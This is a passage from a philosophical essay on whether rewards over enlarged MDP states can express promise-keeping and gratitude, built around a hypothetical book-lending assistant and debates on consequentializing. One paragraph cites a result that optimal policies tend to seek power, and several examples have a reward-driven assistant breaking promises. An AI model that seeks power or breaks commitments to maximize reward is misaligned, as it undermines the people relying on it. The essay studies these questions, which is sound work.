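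Another reply is to restrict what utility can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* assigns value only to the state at a final time. Suppose that state shows only who has the book. If the assistant gives it to Ana in one history and to Ben in another, and could have given it to either of them each time, no values can make both choices strictly best. The restriction therefore has content, but it rules out keeping promises along with much else. Ross would object that it assumes only the result matters, which he denies. Promise-keeping becomes possible again if the final state includes the promise, but the shirt rule does too if the state includes the shirt.

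Claims about what most rewards favour depend on what counts as the state in the same way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to seek power in most MDPs and for most reward functions. This tendency disappears if the environment is deterministic, the same actions are always available, and a designer draws a separate random reward for each action after each full history, because every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be optimal.

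Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use the same construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to show that a reward for well-behaved AI exists. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in $H$. If $H$ isn't empty, then for some reward of this form, the best policies stay within $H$. Leike and colleagues call this trivial, and go on to ask whether a reward model could represent the reward, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases. The proof also doesn't specify which histories belong in $H$, so it can't show whether an assistant that ignores a forgotten promise has behaved well.

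### What would rule something out?

If a designer fixes the record before observing the assistant, evidence can refute the claim that the assistant's choices are strictly best under some reward on that record. Suppose the record has one entry, for whether a promise to Ana stands. If the assistant then gives Ana the book on a red-shirt day and Ben the book on a blue-shirt day, with no promise either time, no reward on that record can make both choices strictly best. The claim stays refutable only if the designer doesn't use Herb's defence and add an entry for shirts afterwards.

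The fixed record still allows four policies: keep the promise, always choose Ana, always choose Ben, or give Ana the book only if nobody promised it to her. A designer who fixed a record of shirts instead would have an equally testable claim, but could not reward promise-keeping.

A limit on the size of the automaton excludes far more. Suppose each event is a promise, a release or a red shirt. There are 59,049 histories of ten events, so there are $2^{59{,}049}$ ways to choose between Ana and Ben after them. An automaton with two internal states and a fixed starting state has six transitions, each with two possible destinations, and one choice of recipient for each state, which allows at most $2^6 \times 2^2 = 256$ policies. These include the policy that keeps promises until Ana releases the assistant, but also the policy that gives Ana the book from her first red shirt until the next release,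 so limiting the size doesn't favour promises over shirts.

An automaton's size also means little until somebody specifies the labels it reads. With the label "Ana ought to get the book today", an automaton with one internal state can handle every case, because all the moral judgement is built into the detector for that label.

The designer could limit the labels to "promise" and "release", and then the shirt couldn't affect anything. But without a label for "Ana has forgotten", the assistant has to treat a forgotten promise like any other. The designer has then settled the dispute between Narveson and Hart in Hart's favour, perhaps without anyone noticing.

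Prediction is a different sort of test, because it compares a proposed reward with what the assistant goes on to do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a utility function by how well it predicts an agent's actions, on the assumption that the agent usually but not always picks the better one. A parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably it does so:

$$P(a \mid h) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(h,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(h,a')}}.$$

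Suppose an assistant always gives Ana the book if it has promised to, and otherwise gives it to Ben. With the promise machine's figures and $\beta = 1$, the predicted probability of its choice is 98% after a promise and 73% without one. If the utility function ignores promises and the two situations are equally common, the best fit is $\beta = 0$, which gives each choice a probability of 50%.

The reward $R_\pi$ would fit past behaviour perfectly, though, so the test has to use new cases. $R_\pi$ predicts nothing about these, because writing it down for a new history requires already knowing what the assistant will do there. The shirt rule does make predictions. If Ana wore red on exactly the days when a promise stood, the shirt rule and the promise rule fit the past equally well. A promise on a day when she wears blue would distinguish them, because only the promise rule predicts that she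 will get the book.

This can show which past differences the assistant responds to, but not which ones it should respond to. If a designer had trained the assistant with a reward that depended on shirts, the shirt rule would predict its behaviour best. The equivalence theorem applies whether the reward depends on shirts or promises, and the smallest record contains whatever the reward depends on. Leaving the shirt out is therefore a judgment about reasons, just as including the promise is, though it is so easy that a designer may never notice making it.

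## Does putting a promise into the state explain why it binds?

Adding a promise to the state is very similar to what moral philosophers call consequentializing. Philosophers who do this take a theory on which some acts are wrong whatever their results, and restate it as one on which people should always bring about the best outcome. Supporters and critics of consequentializing disagree about how much it explains.

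### Counting the act as part of its outcome

The method described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* counts as part of an act's outcome everything that would be true if the agent did it, including that the agent broke a promise. A classical utilitarian counts only what the act causes, such as pleasure and pain. The method then ranks outcomes so that the acts with the top-ranked outcomes are the ones the original theory permits. For example, one theory holds that people should obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The restated theory ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which the agent breaks one. Lying is still wrong, but now because its outcome ranks lower.

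The assistant's promise to Ana fits this pattern. "Ben gets the book" becomes two outcomes, one with a broken promise, which earns 6, and one without, which earns 11. The general method, which Douglas Portmore calls the Footian Procedure after Philippa Foot, is to rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. A reward of 1 for following a policy and 0 for departing from it applies the same method numerically.

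### Whose broken promises should count?

Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise, but only by breaking one of his own. On the common-sense view, he should keep his promise. A ranking that treats all broken promises as equally bad implies that he should break it, because two broken promises are worse than one. If each broken promise carries a penalty of 5, the total penalty is 5 if he breaks his and 10 if he keeps it. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the total for keeping his promise is still twice the total for breaking it.

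Amartya Sen and others therefore let the ranking depend on who is acting. Abe should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise and Bert and Carl break theirs, because each man has a special responsibility for his own promises.

This settles whose promises a reward should track. If a machine penalizes the label "somebody breaks a promise", the assistant will break its promise to Ana whenever that stops two other people from breaking theirs. The label has to be "this assistant breaks a promise". That label is easy to formalize, because a reward function can belong to a single agent. But a company that runs a thousand assistants is a bystander to each promise and would presumably rather see one broken than two. If it writes that preference into a reward that all the assistants share, each of them will break a promise to keep two others from being broken. To get assistants that keep their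 promises, the company has to give each one a preference that the company doesn't share.

Even that may not be enough. Suppose that keeping today's promise to Ana would leave the assistant unable to keep two other promises tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 5 for breaking today's promise and a discounted 9 for breaking tomorrow's two, so the assistant breaks its promise to Ana. Muñoz (2020) discusses a similar case in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*. You have set a runaway trolley on course to kill five people, and you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. If you push him, you will have committed one murder instead of five, yet pushing him still seems wrong. To match that verdict, the ranking must also depend on the time of acting. The intuition is much weaker for promises, and a designer might be content with an assistant that breaks one promise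 to keep two.

Michael Smith defends rankings that differ from agent to agent. As Liberman explains Smith's view, "valuable" always means valuable to somebody, so my pleasure can affect what I should do without affecting what you should do. Many philosophers think this gives up what was distinctive about consequentialism. Brad Hooker adds that a theory that postulates enough to match every ordinary verdict ends up "explaining very little".

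### Three reasons for restating a theory

People consequentialize for different reasons, and Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, separates three arguments that critics often run together.

Portmore finds it compelling that bringing about the best outcome is never wrong, but he can't accept acts that utilitarianism permits, such as killing innocent people for a small gain in total pleasure. He wants a better theory, and a restated one would keep the compelling idea without permitting such acts.

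James Dreier wants to show that the original theory and the restated one are the same theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He suspects that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from our idea of what to choose. Schroeder points out that Dreier and Portmore can't both be right, because Portmore needs the restated theory to be more attractive than the original, which is impossible if they are the same theory.

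Seth Lazar restates duties as values so that he can use decision theory to work out what people should do when they are unsure of the facts. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele build models for similar purposes, and concede that their models distort or hide the justification that a person acting from duty would give.

Enlarging the state most resembles the work of Lazar and of Colyvan, Cox and Steele. Bacchus and colleagues wanted to use planning methods that work only for MDPs, and a designer can add a promise to the state without any view about why promises matter. The equivalence theorem proves an exact match between two models that both already have rewards, so it doesn't support Dreier. The disputed step is turning "the assistant ought to keep its promise" into "breaking a promise has a reward of −5", and the designer does this before the theorem applies.

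Even as a tool, a single ranking can still mislead, because it puts different kinds of failing side by side. Schroeder describes acts that are wrong although they have better results, such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. A single ranking places such an act just below the least good permitted one, alongside failings such as giving slightly too little to charity. Similarly, the promise machine gives a reward of 6 for giving Ben the book in breach of a promise, and it would give the same reward for giving him a worn copy that was worth 6 to him. Only the record shows that the assistant wronged somebody in the first case.

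What a designer leaves out of the state also matters. Christopher Murray proposed adjusting a standard measure of lost health for ethical values only where people broadly agreed on them. He cited plenty of evidence that people care how health is distributed, but left distribution out because the evidence on the details conflicted. Schroeder thinks that officials who rely on such measures have probably paid too little attention to distribution as a result. A designer who records only uncontroversial obligations would likewise leave out forgotten promises, and the assistant would treat those promises as if nobody had made them.

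### Are the two theories really the same?

Schroeder answers Dreier with a theory Robert Nozick once sketched, which tells us to maximize the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss, while the rule against sacrificing people only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. This gives somebody who holds the theory a good reason to call happiness "goodness" and the rule something else, so the difference between the theories is more than a choice of words.

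Frank Jackson's example raises a different problem for Dreier. Wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms, and dreadful things if I raise only the left. If I raise neither, things will be all right. I am free to raise both, but I know that if I raise the left I won't raise the right. Some philosophers say I shouldn't raise my left arm, because of what would follow. Others say I should, because it is part of the best thing I could do. Both groups rank the outcomes the same way but disagree about the act, so "ought to be done" can't just mean "has the top-ranked outcome".

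The same question comes up when an assistant decides whether to make a promise. Suppose the bonus and the penalty in the promise machine are both 5, and imperfect training has left the assistant likely to break its promises. Promising Ana the book is worth 13.5 if the assistant then does the best thing, and 5.4 if it gives the book to Ben. Saying nothing is worth 9.9, so the assistant should promise only if 13.5 is the right figure to use for promising. The rewards don't determine which figure to use. Standard planning methods choose 13.5 by assuming that the assistant will act optimally later.

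### Is the ranking a gimmick?

Nozick thought that restated theories were gimmicks. Dreier and Lazar can ignore this objection, since Dreier thinks the notation is arbitrary and Lazar only wants something he can calculate with. Portmore has to answer it, because he wants people to believe the restated theory.

Portmore responds by avoiding the Footian Procedure. He starts from separate judgments about which outcomes people should prefer and which acts are right, then revises each in light of the other. Suppose a theory requires a parent to turn in a daughter to the police, but it seems that the parent should prefer the outcome in which she stays free. One of the two judgments must be revised, and it may be the theory's verdict, so Portmore's method doesn't guarantee a match with the original theory. In Abe's case, the ranking has independent support, because people should blame themselves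 more for breaking their own promise than for letting two others break theirs.

The same question applies to the penalty of 5. If its only justification is that any number above 1 produces the right choice, Nozick's complaint is fair. The complaint is less fair if the designer can explain what is bad about breaking a promise to Ana and why that outweighs one unit of use.

Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, argues that the theories people consequentialize can just as easily be "deontologized", or restated as theories of duty. For example, utilitarianism becomes a Kantian theory if we add that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximizes pleasure. We could also describe any reward-maximizing assistant as obeying one long rule, its policy. So being able to write promise-keeping as a reward is no evidence that promises bind because of the value of outcomes.

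### Is it wrong because it is bad, or bad because it is wrong?

E. F. Carritt and Ross argued that if a broken promise is a bad thing, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong, so consequentialists can't use its badness to explain why it is wrong. Portmore replies that his critics have the explanation backwards. He argues that everyone who acts intentionally aims to make the world go some way, even a runner whose only aim is to run. He concludes that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring one way the world could go to another.

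The promise machine follows Carritt's order, since the designer first thought that the assistant should keep its promises and then looked for a penalty that would make it do so. This doesn't refute Portmore, because why a designer chose a penalty is a separate question from why an act is wrong. But it does make it circular to explain the assistant's duty by pointing to the penalty.

Muñoz distinguishes reasons that lie in an act's results, such as "five people would die", from "responsive" reasons, which lie in the situation the agent faces, such as "I promised". He argues that consequentialism is compelling only to someone who thinks acting is just producing outcomes. A consequentialist might try to cover promises by counting the past as part of the outcome. Muñoz replies that this concedes that there are responsive reasons, because a past fact that affects what one should do is a responsive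 reason, whatever one calls it.

He also notes that the past is the same whatever the agent does next, so it can't by itself make one option worse than another. A little algebra shows what this means for a reward. Let $p$ record whether there was a promise, and split the reward for giving the book to $a$ into three parts:

$$R(p,a) = u(a) + f(p) + g(p,a).$$

Here $u$ is the use somebody gets from the book, $f$ depends only on whether there was a promise, and $g$ depends on the promise and the recipient together. In a comparison between Ana and Ben, $f$ cancels:

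$$R(p,\text{Ana}) - R(p,\text{Ben}) = \big[u(\text{Ana}) - u(\text{Ben})\big] + \big[g(p,\text{Ana}) - g(p,\text{Ben})\big].$$

With a promise in force, the first bracket is −1 and the second is 5, so Ana wins by 4. The promise affects the choice only through $g$, which scores how the act relates to the past, in this case the fact that this gift would break that promise. Adding the promise to the state makes it possible to write such a term, but Ross and Moore disagreed about whether the term should be zero.

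Christopher Howard objects to the motive that a restated theory seems to recommend. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural explanation of why you shouldn't is that the sixth person is not a mere means of saving the others. Howard thinks a consequentializer has to say instead that you should prefer to avoid being a killer yourself, which sounds self-indulgent. An assistant that gives Ana her book to avoid losing 5 is open to the same objection, because it acts to prevent its own loss and hardly for Ana's sake.

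The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that explanations can have several steps. The victim's value may be why you should prefer not to kill, and that preference may be why killing is wrong. Similarly, Ana's claim to the book could be why the outcome with the broken promise ranks low. The reply works as a defence of consistency, but the interesting step is then the one from Ana's claim to the ranking, which a penalty in a table doesn't explain.

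### Is keeping a promise good in itself?

A consequentialist could say that a kept promise is simply a good thing, like pleasure or friendship. Pettit (2018), in *Three Mistakes about Doing Good (and Bad)*, explains how such a good can count among an act's consequences. Suppose you borrow a treasured book, say you will return it, and do. Returning it makes the owner happy. By convention, returning it also keeps a promise, though keeping the promise is not a separate event that the return causes. Pettit thinks it is still a good you have done. Counting kept promises as goods in this way would handle many of the awkward cases, including Alyssa's promise to review the airline.

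In Liberman's account, Peter Railton replies that the point of a consequentialist theory is to explain moral notions, such as rightness and virtue, in terms of nonmoral goods. Pleasure and friendship are such goods, but keeping a promise is good only as far as it shows integrity, loyalty or gratitude, which are already moral qualities. Listing it as a basic good therefore assumes part of what the theory is supposed to explain.

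Liberman suggests two answers for Pettit. Pettit could deny that consequentialism is about reducing the moral to the non-moral, and say that its core is promoting values, or trying to get more of them in the world, rather than honouring them in one's own conduct. Or he could accept Railton's standard and trace the value of kept promises to something non-moral, such as trust between strangers or the ability to cooperate.

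Both answers face problems already seen in the cases of the promise machine and Abe. If trust and cooperation are what matter, there is very little reason to keep a promise that everyone has forgotten. If kept promises are goods to be promoted, an agent has a reason to make promises just to keep them, like the assistant with the bonus. Pettit describes a neutral value as one that anyone might treat as a value, whoever they are and whoever they are connected to. If kept promises have that kind of value, Bert's and Carl's count for as much as Abe's, and Abe should break his own.

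Liberman considers the question open, and the force of Railton's objection does seem to depend on what one wants from a theory. Treating promise-keeping as a basic good is harmless if one only wants to know what to do, but it offers no further explanation of why promises bind.

### Duties that no single ranking fits

Campbell Brown argues that some theories can't be restated, because they allow dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. If the assistant has promised the same book to both Ana and Ben, perhaps it does wrong whoever gets it. But if "wrong" means "ranked below some alternative", and the ranking has a top, then at least one act isn't wrong. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson suggests ranking the outcomes in a circle, so that each is below another. A designer can't do this, because numbers can't be ranked in a circle, as Maurice's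 holiday plans showed. A designer could call any act with a penalty wrong, even if it is the best one available, but then "wrong" would no longer mean "not the best".

Consequentializers have had more success with options, cases in which more than one act is morally permitted. Suppose you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache. You may take the aspirin or give it away. Theodore Sider ranks outcomes by how good they are overall and, separately, by how good they are for people other than the agent. An act is permitted unless some alternative ranks higher in both rankings.

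In the promise machine, the assistant either always had to promise or always had to stay silent. A similar pair of rankings would help with this problem. One score could be the use people get from the book and the other what Ana gets, with 5 subtracted from both for a broken promise. With the same discounting as before, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Overall score | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
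| Say nothing, give Ben the book | 9.9 | 0 |
| Say nothing, give Ana the book | 9 | 9 |
| Promise, give Ana the book | 9 | 9 |
| Promise, give Ben the book | 5.4 | −4.5 |

No plan beats any of the first three on both scores, so the assistant may promise or not. Once it has promised, giving the book to Ben scores lower on both than giving it to Ana, so it must keep the promise, as the ordinary view of promising holds. But the method needs two rankings, so an agent that maximizes a single reward can't follow it unless the designer gives the permitted plans exactly equal reward. Adding more of the past to the state would not change this.

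### Is a reward a reason?

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask what a reward corresponds to in moral terms. The two candidates are a reason for or against an act and an amount of goodness or badness. A reward can't correspond to rightness, because rewards come in degrees and an act is either right or not.

They find problems with both. An act usually has several reasons for and against it, but only one reward. The reasons also differ in kind, as promises and harms do, and are more than numbers to add up. Goodness has a similar problem. Going for a run is good for your health and bad for your comfort, and smoking is the reverse, but a single reward can make an act good or bad in only one respect.

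In a case like Ross's broken appointment, you miss dinner with a friend to save a drowning child. Your promise to your friend is still a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why you feel you should apologize afterwards. A single number for "save the child, miss dinner" combines that reason with the reason to save the child.

A designer can keep the values apart by giving the agent a separate reward for each one, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do. Their method ranks the values in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the order shouldn't be fixed, because a child's welfare matters more than a promise in this case but may matter less in another. A promise to a friend could easily outweigh a child's wish for a second ice cream.

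Knoks and Slavkovik examine actions, policies and rewards as candidates for reasons. An entry in the state looks like a better candidate. "The assistant promised Ana the book" is a fact about the situation, it counts in favour of an act, and somebody could cite it when Ben asks why he didn't get the book. The penalty of 5 is then more like the weight of the reason than the reason itself.

Knoks and Slavkovik also separate two requests for an explanation. We can ask why it was right to give Ana the book, and the answer is that the assistant had promised it to her. We can also ask why having promised counts in favour of anything, and to answer that we need a moral theory, such as Scanlon's account of assurance or Owens's account of authority. With the promise in the state, a designer can trace the assistant's choice back to the promise, which answers the first question, but the state contains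 nothing that bears on the second.

### How the four claims fare

The view that promises and gratitude depend on the past combined four claims, and the enlarged state does better with some than with others.

**Verdicts vary with the past.** An agent that looks only at the present state can still act on such verdicts about a promise, as long as the state includes the promise. If the worry was that it couldn't, enlarging the state answers it completely. The exceptions are objectives that no reward on histories can express, and most promises are not among them.

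**The past event itself is the reason.** The state can represent this claim but doesn't explain it. A designer can build an assistant that keeps forgotten promises, as Ross would, or one that ignores them, as Narveson would, but the model doesn't settle which is right. Recording a promise in the state doesn't refute Ross, because the record is a present fact about a promise that was made in the past. If somebody deletes the record, the assistant has still promised.

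**The agent owes the duty to a particular person.** The promise machine represents part of this, since Ana's release ends the duty and the repair goes to her. But a machine with the same structure can represent a traffic rule. Suppose a delivery robot must not cross a road while a light is red. Green lifts the restriction, crossing on red reduces the reward by 5, and the robot must then file a report or keep losing reward. The restriction works just like a promise in force, with "the light turns green" in place of "Ana releases the assistant" and the report in place of the apology, yet nobody owes anything to a traffic light. Making the penalty relative to the agent doesn't add the missing person, because it settles whose promises count and not to whom the agent owes them.

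**The right motive or attitude matters.** The enlarged state can include the benefactor's motive if a detector can identify it, but the agent's own motive is harder to handle. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, uses Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. A virtuous customer also pays, but for the right reasons. On Hurley's reading, Aristotle and Kant judge the two acts differently, and this judgment is basic to their theories. A ranking can't reflect this difference unless it includes the agent's reasons. Including them gets the verdict right, but Hurley argues that the ranking then only reproduces the original theory and is no longer a real form of consequentialism. His argument has little force against Ross, who confines duty to acts, but it matters a good deal for Segal, who thinks that a proper response to a favour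 expresses appreciation.

Rewarding the appreciation directly has a different problem. Muñoz imagines a despot who offers you a fortune to resent someone for a lovely present. The money is no reason to resent the giver, and is at most a reason to get yourself hypnotized into resentment. A reward for feeling grateful is the same sort of bribe, because the reason for gratitude is the benefactor's kindness. The case is less clear if the reward only shapes the assistant during training. The assistant might then come to help its benefactors because they were kind, without considering the reward. Its gratitude would lie in this response to kindness, which the reward helped to cause but doesn't describe.

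### The case that nothing is left over

Somebody who thinks that the enlarged state captures everything has a good answer to the traffic light. The promise machine is crude, but a designer could make it also track who may complain of a breach, whose forgiveness counts, what Ana may demand in the meantime and how other people should treat an assistant that lets her down. Each of these affects what somebody should do in some situation, so each can go into a state and a reward. The traffic light then no longer fits, because it can't forgive anyone. If two duties matched in all these respects, it is hard to think of a further fact that would make only one of them owed to a person, and Dreier would say that they differ only in their labels.

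The critics can be asked for an explanation too. Ross doesn't derive the duty to keep promises from anything deeper; he thinks most thoughtful people know there is such a duty. If Ross may stop at "because I promised", a consequentialist may stop at "because a broken promise is worse", and a designer may stop at $g$. The designer can also accept that the reason lies in the past, since the entry in the state is correct only if the assistant really made the promise.

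This is a strong case about what promises require. A careful designer could probably add every part of the practice except motives and freedoms that need more than one ranking. The case is weaker as an account of why promises bind. Even where Ross stops explaining, he claims that promising gives people a reason and the colour of a shirt does not, and that claim could be false. A designer who penalizes breaking promises but not ignoring red shirts relies on the same claim. Defending it would require the arguments that Ross, Scanlon and Owens were already having.
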